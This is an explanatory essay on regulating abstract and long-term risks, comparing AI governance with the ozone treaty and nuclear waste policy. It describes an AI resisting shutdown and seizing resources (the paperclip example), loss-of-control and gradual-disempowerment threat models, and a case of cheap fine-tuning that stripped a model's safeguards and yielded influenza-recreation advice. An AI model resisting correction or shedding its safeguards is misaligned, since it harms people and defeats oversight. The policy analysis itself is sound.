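# Regulating Abstract and Long-Term Risks

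## Why some risks do not fit ordinary regulation

A risk is abstract when lawmakers cannot specify its form, probability or victims well enough to write a precise rule against it, and long-term when its harm comes years or generations after its cause. The thinning of the ozone layer, radioactive waste, financial crises and climate change have each posed one or both kinds of risk. Legislators now face such risks again with artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many kinds of task.

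Governments can deal with a danger before harm occurs (ex ante), through rules, permits and duties, or afterwards (ex post), through damages and punishment. Much of the recent debate concerns one ex ante tool, the preventive duty, which legally requires a company to identify and reduce a risk. A company can breach this duty even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Supporters want such a duty because more familiar tools fail for some risks.

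### Four steps and a boiler

Ordinary safety regulation relies on four steps. Officials identify the hazard, estimate its size (usually from records of past accidents), and set a standard that an inspector can check. If harm still occurs, a court or an agency traces it to someone it can order to pay or stop.

A faulty boiler passes through all four easily. It can explode or leak carbon monoxide, so regulators can name the hazard. Many boilers are in use and some fail every year, so engineers can count the failures. A rule can require a relief valve that opens at a stated pressure, and an inspector can test the valve in minutes. If the boiler injures a tenant, investigators can identify the maker from the plate on the wreck and check whether the landlord has a service record.

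Some harms from AI fit the same pattern. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a language model that offers medical advice. If it is wrong in 1 per cent of consultations, and each wrong answer leads to an average liability claim of $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. These figures are invented, but a hospital could collect real ones, and an insurer or a regulator would know how to use them.

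### Where the steps fail

A harm is diffuse when it has many contributors and many victims, so that no single cause explains any one loss. If a thousand chimneys each add a little to the haze over a city, for example, a resident with asthma cannot trace an attack to any one of them. Even if everyone agrees on how harmful the smoke is, the resident may have no claim against anyone.

Delay also makes harm harder to trace to those responsible, since by the time it appears the company may have dissolved and the officials who approved its conduct may have retired. Flawed standards also take longer to correct. Inspectors learn from accidents within a few years that a valve rule is too lax, but a rule about a harm forty years away can stay wrong that long. Estimates of distant harm also depend heavily on discounting, which reduces future losses by a yearly percentage.

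When a hazard is hard to specify, the later steps of regulation are hard too, because officials have nothing to count and inspectors have nothing to measure. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, observes that AI systems will predictably fail, since all software does, but that how they will fail is much less predictable. This makes it difficult to set standards in advance, because those standards have to address how a system will fail.

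A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome so bad that it can dominate the expected loss. Such risks are hard to estimate. Complex systems, as Kaminski notes, often produce very many tiny events and a few enormous ones, so a long quiet record is weak evidence about the next event. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, so ten thousand measurements are enough to predict the spread of heights in the next ten thousand people closely. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If its yearly probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion a year; if it is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million. When no such disaster has ever happened, experts may disagree by that factor of a thousand without either side being careless. The loss would also exceed what any company could pay, making the company judgment-proof.

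| Difficulty | Step that fails first | What goes wrong | The boiler, by contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse harm | Tracing | No one contributor explains any one loss | One boiler, one cellar |
| Delayed harm | Tracing, and correction of the standard | The responsible people are gone and mistakes surface late | Failures show within a few years |
| Hard to specify | Naming | Officials cannot say what a failure would look like | Explosion or gas leak |
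| Tail risk | Estimating | Past losses say little about the worst one | Many failures to count |

### Two examples from AI

Loss of control over an AI system means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system that is acting against their interests. It is a good example of a risk that is hard to specify. The best-known illustration, which Kasirzadeh takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips. It resists being switched off and seizes resources because both help it make paperclips, and humanity dies out as a side effect. The story illustrates how very different goals can give a system the same reasons to protect itself and acquire power, but it leaves open which system would do this, how, and what an inspector would see shortly beforehand.

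*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides the risk of losing control of AI into subcomponents and finds only weak plausibility for most of them. Public bodies have responded differently to this uncertainty. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Either choice is defensible. Weak evidence is a fair reason to spend less on a risk when a real risk would produce strong evidence, as with boilers, but it is a poorer reason when the systems are new and keep changing. The paper still concludes that research on loss of control should form part of the basic structure of AI governance.

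The other example, the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more functions, is a diffuse risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them through votes and purchases, but mainly because these systems need people. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot ignore them for long.

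If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Where an economy or a government already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. The damage also spreads from one system to another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even without a takeover by machines. Kulveit and colleagues support the argument about states with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need their citizens less. This example is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but it provides little evidence of how quickly AI would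 trigger it or whether it would lead to catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh describes a related risk, which she calls accumulative, in contrast to the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover. Smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, weaken a society's ability to recover until a shock brings it down. In her scenario, the shock is an AI-driven cyberattack that blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and distrust built up over years prevents a joint response. Even if a court found the attackers, it could not trace the underlying fragility to a single culprit, because thousands of companies, agencies and users each contributed a little.

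*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes and no single event defines. Such a risk is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that GDP could keep growing while people lost their say in what the economy produced, so the usual measures would look healthy. A checkable standard would need a threshold at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous, which Kasirzadeh leaves to other work. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity is the reason to monitor many sectors and share the results, as financial regulators do. This is a reasonable research plan, but regulators cannot yet use it to fine a company.

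Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold this way. He argues that both accounts describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Judging by history, people would notice, organise and fight, and the trend might branch or reverse. This is a real weakness in the two accounts as forecasts, though Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They argue that using one institution to restrain another can merely move the problem. For example, if the state supports citizens whom AI has put out of work, those citizens become dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Opposition would also leave the regulator's problem unsolved, because a movement that won an election on this issue would still have to decide whom to regulate and what to require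 of them.

### Why people neglect such risks

Some risks go unregulated partly because people misjudge them, not only because they are technically difficult to regulate. In February 2021, a week of frost brought down much of the Texas power grid, left millions of people without electricity and killed hundreds. Officials had disregarded warnings about the grid's known weakness in winter storms, according to *Updating Mental Models of Risk*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. The article attributes such failures partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging danger by whatever comes most easily to mind, usually the latest dramatic event. US law reflects the same habit, since the National Flood Insurance Program still relies on maps of past floods, which understate future floods in a changing climate.

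Elected officials have another reason to neglect these risks, even when they understand them well. An official with a four-year term who spends money to prevent a harm expected in thirty years loses political support now, while the benefit goes to a much later officeholder. Voters will probably never see the benefit, because it is the absence of a harm.

Companies do not bear most of the cost of these risks. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, gives the example of an AI tool that writes computer code. If the code contains a security flaw, the programmers who bought the tool suffer somewhat, but most of the loss falls on people who use the finished software and have never heard of the tool. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to take the risk. The victims will struggle to recover their losses. The tool's maker can blame the programmer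 who failed to check the code, each victim may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and the total may be more than the maker or its insurer could pay. Competition makes the problem worse, because a laboratory that slows down to test its model may lose the market to one that does not.

Regulators also know less than the firms they oversee, and Kaminski lists this imbalance of technical expertise among the main obstacles to regulating AI in advance. But Kolt notes that even developers observe only the capabilities they test for, so a model may be able to do things that nobody has discovered. A regulator with full access to the company's files would not learn about these capabilities either.

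These causes of neglect need different remedies. Making companies pay for harm would change their incentives but would not inform regulators about new models. Disclosure rules would give regulators that information, but companies would still not have to pay for the harm. Neither remedy would address officials' short terms or the difficulty of picturing a slow danger.

### Too early, then too late

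Even an attentive and well-informed government faces a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Kolt quotes his classic statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and change is slow and expensive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act too soon, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

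Governments can ease the dilemma by making an effort to learn about the risks early. Kolt suggests that they test leading models themselves or through contractors, require developers to audit their systems and report the results, and protect and reward whistleblowers. All of this can start before anyone knows what the eventual rules should be. It also helps if officials can easily revise the rules. Kolt criticises the draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, for its cumbersome procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses. Waiting to learn more is much less attractive when the harm could be irreversible, because there may be no later chance to apply what was learned.

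### What changes when harms become "risks"

The choice between ex ante rules and ex post liability largely determines which of the four steps matters most. Under a liability regime, a court examines harm that has already happened, so nobody has to describe the hazard in a statute beforehand. Liability depends mostly on tracing the harm to its cause. Kaminski explains that AI makes this difficult because the systems are opaque, expert evidence is expensive, and the harm may be one that no programmer could have foreseen, which matters wherever liability depends on a lack of reasonable care. Ex ante rules avoid the need to trace a cause and can shape a system's design before it hurts anyone, but they require someone to name and estimate the risk and set standards in advance.

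Legislators have mostly chosen to regulate AI ex ante, by describing its harms as risks and requiring companies to assess and reduce them. Kaminski's central point is that this description is a choice with drawbacks. Calling something a risk focuses attention on the future rather than on injuries already suffered, and on whole populations rather than individuals. It also suggests that society has agreed to accept the danger for the sake of some benefit.

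One of Kaminski's cases shows the difference. In 2019, researchers reported on an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm selected fewer than half as many Black patients as it would have without this error. One could see this as a wrong done to particular people who should have received extra care but did not. The researchers instead treated it as a risk. As Kaminski reads their article, they in effect called for reducing the bias rather than ending the algorithm's use.

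Kaminski describes the tendency to repair a technology rather than question its use as "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. She includes it in what she calls the policy baggage of risk regulation, along with a preference for risks that officials can quantify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an example she cites, declined to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Numbers can also conceal judgements. To turn the results of animal experiments into safe limits for people, regulators settled on a factor of one hundred, which seemed scientific but was largely intuitive. Risk regulation also often pays nothing to the injured, and without lawsuits regulators lose a steady source of information about what is going wrong.

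She does not reject risk regulation. In a shorter version of the argument, published in Lawfare as *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she asks regulators to supplement the impact assessments they now rely on and to consider more precautionary approaches. In the longer article, these include bans and licences.

For abstract risks, the complaint about compensation seems to be the weakest part of the criticism. After a catastrophe there may be no solvent defendant, and perhaps no working court, so prevention is nearly all the law can offer. The complaint about counting is much stronger, since a regulator who prefers numbers would leave out both loss of control and gradual disempowerment. A preventive duty also carries a danger, because if the law lets a company decide which risks to assess, the company may well choose the ones it can measure and already knows how to fix.

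### Kolt's gaps and principles

Kolt applies similar concerns to proposals made in the United States and the European Union from 2021 to 2023. He uses Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He finds three gaps in the proposals that could leave such events unaddressed.

The first gap was general-purpose models. A flaw in one of these spreads to every product that other companies build on it, yet the major US proposals did not mention them. The draft AI Act did, but with wide exemptions. A provider could avoid the requirements for high-risk systems by telling customers in the instructions not to use the model for high-risk purposes. The second gap was misuse. Researchers had adapted a drug-discovery model to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, yet the draft Act fully exempted systems built for scientific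 research. The third was systemic harm, the slow erosion of political institutions and shared values. Kolt traces this gap to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which protects individual consumers from defective goods. Political deterioration harms an electorate rather than individual consumers, and it need not involve any single defective product.

His remedy is a set of five principles that he calls "algorithmic preparedness":

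- Anticipation: governments should make it an explicit aim to foresee and reduce large-scale harm to society.
- Diversification: they should use several unrelated measures aimed at different points, from chip suppliers to the companies that deploy finished products, so that the failure of one does not bring down the rest.
- Scalability: oversight should keep working as AI systems multiply, which rules out putting a human supervisor over every automated decision.
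- Experimentation: regulators should test their own methods. They might pay people who find dangerous flaws, vary the rewards at random to see which work best, and plant flaws to learn whether anyone catches them.
- Recalibrating risk: cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

The last principle is the most contestable. Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it is a poor guide to policy in general but useful where nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt acknowledges that strict regulation has bad worst cases too, since heavy restrictions might hold back tools that make AI safer. If either choice could lead to disaster, maximin gives little guidance until someone judges which disaster is worse or more believable, and that judgement reintroduces rough probabilities.

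Later laws have narrowed the gap most for general-purpose models. The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on the companies that provide these models. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report of the same name. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

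The misuse gap has narrowed less. The new laws require developers of the most capable models to address the danger that their models could help people build weapons, but many of the tools that could be misused this way are small and specialised. BISI reports that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards.

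The gap in regulation is still widest for systemic risks. EU law now uses the term "systemic risk", but only for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and the US state laws define catastrophe by the number of deaths and injuries or the monetary value of damage. A slow loss of political influence, spread over thousands of lawful decisions to automate, would not reach such a threshold.

### Is AI too large to regulate?

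*Governing Hyperobjects* (Potts 2025) argues that conventional regulation cannot contain AI, even if its gaps are patched. Potts takes the word "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who coined it for things so widely spread in time and space that nobody can see them whole. Morton's main example is global warming, because a person can feel a hot day but can see the climate only through models. In Potts's account, AI is also a hyperobject because it exists on countless machines at once, looks different to each person who meets it, and is so entangled with daily life that nobody can get away from it.

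Potts then draws on control theory, the study of how to steer a system by measuring its output and adjusting its inputs. He argues that a controller must stand outside the system and have a model of it, and that regulators of AI can do neither. They would have to make AI legible to the state, write limits on what AI systems and people may do, and enforce those limits. Potts writes that "each of these steps is doomed to failure." He proposes instead that communities of people and machines govern from within, through shared rules they build into the software.

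The conditions he sets are too strict, as his own example of a working controller shows. A central bank watches inflation and adjusts interest rates, but it is part of the economy it steers and has only a rough model of it. It makes mistakes, sometimes bad ones, yet few people conclude that monetary policy is impossible. Regulators also seldom control a whole phenomenon. For example, governments reduce traffic deaths by licensing drivers, inspecting cars and setting speed limits.

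Potts also concedes that any particular AI system in operation is easy to treat as an ordinary object that regulators can target and contain. The companies that develop these systems are ordinary too, with addresses, directors and bank accounts, and few organisations have the computing power to train the most capable models. This helps considerably with regulating loss of control. The hazard is hard to describe, but it would arise in some identifiable model, so a legislature can decide who must search for it without knowing what the failure will look like.

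The hyperobject argument is stronger for gradual disempowerment. Every developer could obey every rule about its own models while people went on losing influence, because the loss comes from how the rest of society uses those models. *Dimensional Characterization* therefore expects much of the risk management to happen downstream, in how societies integrate AI and whether people's economic needs are still met. Tax, labour and election law cover those matters, and all are conventional regulation, though none makes a single company responsible for preventing disempowerment.

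## How the ozone layer was protected before the harm was proved

Governments began restricting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer about ten years before anyone could show that the damage was real. The layer, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs ultraviolet-B radiation from the Sun that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled deodorant out of spray cans and cleaned circuit boards.

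The risk was diffuse, since hundreds of millions of people used products containing CFCs, and long-term, since the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades. Nobody knew how large it was, but it was much less abstract than the risk of losing control of AI, because chemists had described how the damage would happen.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published that description in *Nature* in 1974. Industry liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, Molina and Rowland argued, nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle:

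Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Laboratory work supported the chemistry, and the British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs in air far from any factory. But nobody had observed a loss of ozone, and ozone varies so much with season and weather that a small loss would not have been noticeable. Forecasts also changed as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, over 16 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

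Some governments restricted CFCs before the harm was proved. In 1977 the US Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, without having to prove harm first. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway then banned CFCs in most spray cans. The bans cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks. The European Community asked only for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity. None of these measures did much to limit the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam or solvents, and growth in those uses gradually offset the reductions from aerosols.

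In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025). It committed them to do research and exchange data but set no limit on any chemical. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide aerosol ban, while the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed a measure it had already adopted at home.

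Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by around 40 per cent in about a decade. No model had predicted anything like it. Scientists still disagreed over whether chlorine, solar activity or a change in the winds was the cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987 to negotiate actual limits. The negotiators therefore left the Antarctic hole out of their arguments and relied on the models of slow global loss. The measurements that settled the cause, taken by aircraft that flew into the hole, became public about two weeks after the signing.

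Those measurements confirmed that chlorine was responsible, but not quite in the way the 1974 paper had described. Molina and Rowland had described reactions between gases, whereas the chlorine and bromine that people have released react with cloud particles in the very cold air over Antarctica, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. They had identified the right chemical but had not foreseen the worst of the damage. This was enough for policy, because the remedy for either kind of damage was to release less chlorine. A regulator can sometimes act without knowing how a harm will occur if all the plausible harms share a cause.

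### How a weak treaty became strict

The Montreal Protocol placed its duties on states, which passed them on to producers and importers through quotas and bans. It did not require any company to look for risks. Each state had to limit its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by the ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11, a common CFC. CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8, so cutting ten tonnes of it counted as cutting eight. This let each country make its cheapest cuts first.

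The original limits were modest. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, chemicals used mainly in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years. Under these limits, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

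The treaty required the parties to review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments of the science, technology and economics. If an assessment supported stricter limits on a chemical already in the treaty, the parties could adopt an "adjustment". They had to seek consensus first, but if they failed to reach it, a large enough majority could decide. The adjustment then bound every party six months after official notice, without ratification by national parliaments. A government could not opt out of an adjustment and stay in the treaty. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

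This procedure soon proved useful. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Trade measures discouraged states from staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A company would have gained little by moving its factory to a country that had not joined, because it could no longer have sold to most of its customers. Poorer countries also needed help with the cost of switching. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays for new equipment and training. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat,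 the UN office that serves the treaty.

The United States had a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits by 2165, in 1985 dollars, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefit was $1,373 billion even if the United States made the cuts alone. Cass Sunstein, who discusses these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), thinks they explain much of the American support for the treaty.

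The estimated benefits assume that the science was right, and they also depend on how one values distant lives, since many would go to people born long after 1987. But they exceed the costs by so much that the conclusion holds even with a great deal of doubt about either. If the whole benefit depended on the ozone hypothesis being true, the treaty would have been worth its cost at any probability above about 0.6 per cent (the cost of 21 divided by the benefit of 3,575).

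### What the treaty achieved

The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Chlorine from these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026). If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, which come from the 2022 scientific assessment. NASA's latest estimate for the Antarctic hole is somewhat later, in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and its executive summary is already out.

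The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Weather caused most of the difference. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, enlarged the area cold enough for rapid ozone loss. With chlorine at its level in 2000, the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) accounted for this variation by examining the pattern of ozone change across months and altitudes. It matched the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine, which is much better evidence of recovery than a small hole in any one year.

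The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators expected little of it to leak and its use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of it escapes rather than the assumed 0.5 per cent. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, the study's recovery date would be about 2066, compared with 2040 in the 2022 assessment. The study therefore evidently measures recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

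Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them as well. Countries still report lower emissions of one of them, HFC-23, than scientists infer from measurements of the air. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

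### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle often cite the ozone case. The principle concerns how to respond to a serious threat before the science is settled. Under its weak form, uncertainty alone does not justify delay. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, applies this form to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. The strong form calls for precaution whenever an activity may cause harm, and requires those who want to go ahead to prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to the strong form.

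Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is incoherent. Almost any course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids all of them. He thinks people who find the principle helpful are usually looking at one set of risks and ignoring the rest. For example, a country that rejects nuclear power as unsafe may burn more coal. The same problem applies to CFCs, which manufacturers introduced around 1930 because earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, had poisoned people in their homes. A strict demand for proof of safety would have counted against both CFCs and the refrigerants they replaced.

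One reply is to keep the principle for catastrophes. Sunstein himself supports a version of this, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out its conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using an idea from John Rawls. Gardiner defends maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes alone, but only if:

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
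- the other options have outcomes they could not accept; and
- those outcomes are realistic possibilities, so that not every imaginable disaster counts.

These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection because they rule out most everyday risks. Ozone depletion met them fairly well in 1987. Nobody could give a reliable probability of severe depletion, the chemistry made it a realistic threat, and the gain from keeping CFCs was small next to the possible loss. But the EPA's figures supported action without maximin. Maximin is needed where caution is expensive and nobody can defend even a rough probability, and we can learn little about such cases from the ozone treaty.

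AI may be one of them. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that AI's uncertain costs and benefits call for a precautionary approach. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting with research and development, as well as particular uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis. This is partly because, unlike earlier inventions, AI models acquire abilities their developers did not plan, have opaque inner workings, and can increasingly act on their own. The possible harms range from discrimination to human extinction, and a rule about one application would miss most of them.

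Maximin would support this conclusion if Gardiner's conditions held, but the condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Arbel and colleagues agree that AI could bring enormous benefits, and say that these deserve equal consideration. Giving up a cure for a common cancer would be far worse than giving up spray deodorant. Arbel and colleagues argue that without safeguards the benefits may never arrive or may go only to a few. This is a plausible argument for testing and oversight, which would delay a useful product by months. It is much less convincing as an argument for a long ban on development, which could also lead to deaths.

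*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. If it is, states cannot wait for scientific certainty before acting on a threat to life, and their existing duty to protect the right to life already requires them, without a new treaty, to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

The duty to protect life is well established, and the UN Human Rights Committee has read it to cover reasonably foreseeable threats. The claim about precaution is more doubtful. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, although an international tribunal on the law of the sea spoke in 2011 of a trend in that direction. Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is not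 zero. But many activities carry some tiny risk of catastrophe, so the argument needs something like Gardiner's demand for a realistic threat. Even a court that accepted the whole argument would still have to say what states must do, as the Montreal Protocol did by specifying chemicals, percentages and dates.

### Adaptive regulation and its limits

The Protocol dealt with uncertainty by setting provisional limits and revising them over time. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for emerging technologies. The paper draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who has compared regulation to a technology with its own benefits and side effects. Regulators of a new technology know little at first, and the technology keeps changing, so the paper proposes scheduled reviews and regular updates to the rules. For tail risks,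 it recommends that regulators specify the extreme outcomes in advance and work through scenarios that could lead to them.

The paper also warns of "reactive" risks, which arise when people respond to a rule by evading it or turning against it. It therefore recommends preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. People have evaded the ozone treaty too. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

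Without those stations, the violation might have continued for much longer. Adaptive regulation depends on this feedback, and even the ozone regime may be losing some of it. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November meeting, the parties discussed new stations in regions with poor coverage, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

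It also helps if mistakes can be undone. CFCs already in the air cannot be recalled, but the ozone layer repairs itself once emissions stop, so a limit that was too weak in 1987 was still worth tightening in 1990. Some decisions about AI are harder to correct. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A leading model of that period, Llama 2, was a file of about 140 gigabytes that anyone could download in little more than an hour. A government that later decided such a model was too dangerous could stop new downloads, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had.

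Revision also takes time. Nine years passed between the first limits and the end of most CFC production in developed countries. A review every four years suits gases that persist for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months. Faster reviews would help only if evidence of harm also emerged quickly. The Collingridge dilemma would remain wherever a technology became entrenched before that evidence was available.

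Ozone depletion was also easier to regulate than most long-term risks because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could control the chemicals where they were made, without inspecting the refrigerators that used them. A small number of companies likewise train the most capable AI models, so the comparison is encouraging in this respect.

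Substitutes could be developed, though most were not ready when the treaty was signed. DuPont had largely stopped its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when limits looked probable again. Once the limits were in place, electronics firms found that they could clean many circuit boards with water-based methods or skip the cleaning. The treaty created much of the demand that made substitutes available, and each success made the next cut easier to accept.

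Above all, the parties could agree on what to measure. They could add up the different chemicals in one weighted total and compare it with the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere to see whether the limits were working. AI regulators can measure incidents, computing power or scores on safety tests, but none of these is as closely related to the risk of losing control, so a developer could improve its score on every test while the danger grew.

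## Nuclear waste and the protection of people not yet born

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any state has lasted. Some of its radioactive elements decay very slowly, and if groundwater carried them to a well, people who drank from it would face a higher risk of cancer. Victims of a reactor accident can claim compensation, which in the United States comes from pooled insurance, but buried waste may harm people who are not yet born, long after the companies that produced it have gone.

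Nuclear waste is an extreme long-term risk but not a very abstract one. Physicists know how quickly each element decays, and doctors know roughly what radiation does to the body. It is much harder to predict how containers, rock and water will behave while the waste remains dangerous, or who will be living nearby.

### A fee, a deadline and a mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for the country's spent fuel. The Department of Energy had to find a site, build an underground repository and start collecting fuel from power plants by 31 January 1998. The EPA would set the safety standard, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would decide whether the repository met it. Customers of nuclear utilities paid through a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which covers a congressional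 hearing. The principle was that the people who used the electricity should pay to dispose of the waste.

Commercial generators had paid $21.8 billion in fees by September 2025, and interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*.

Choosing a site went less well. The Act called for a scientific search for two sites, but in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert about 100 miles north-west of Las Vegas.

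### From 10,000 years to a million

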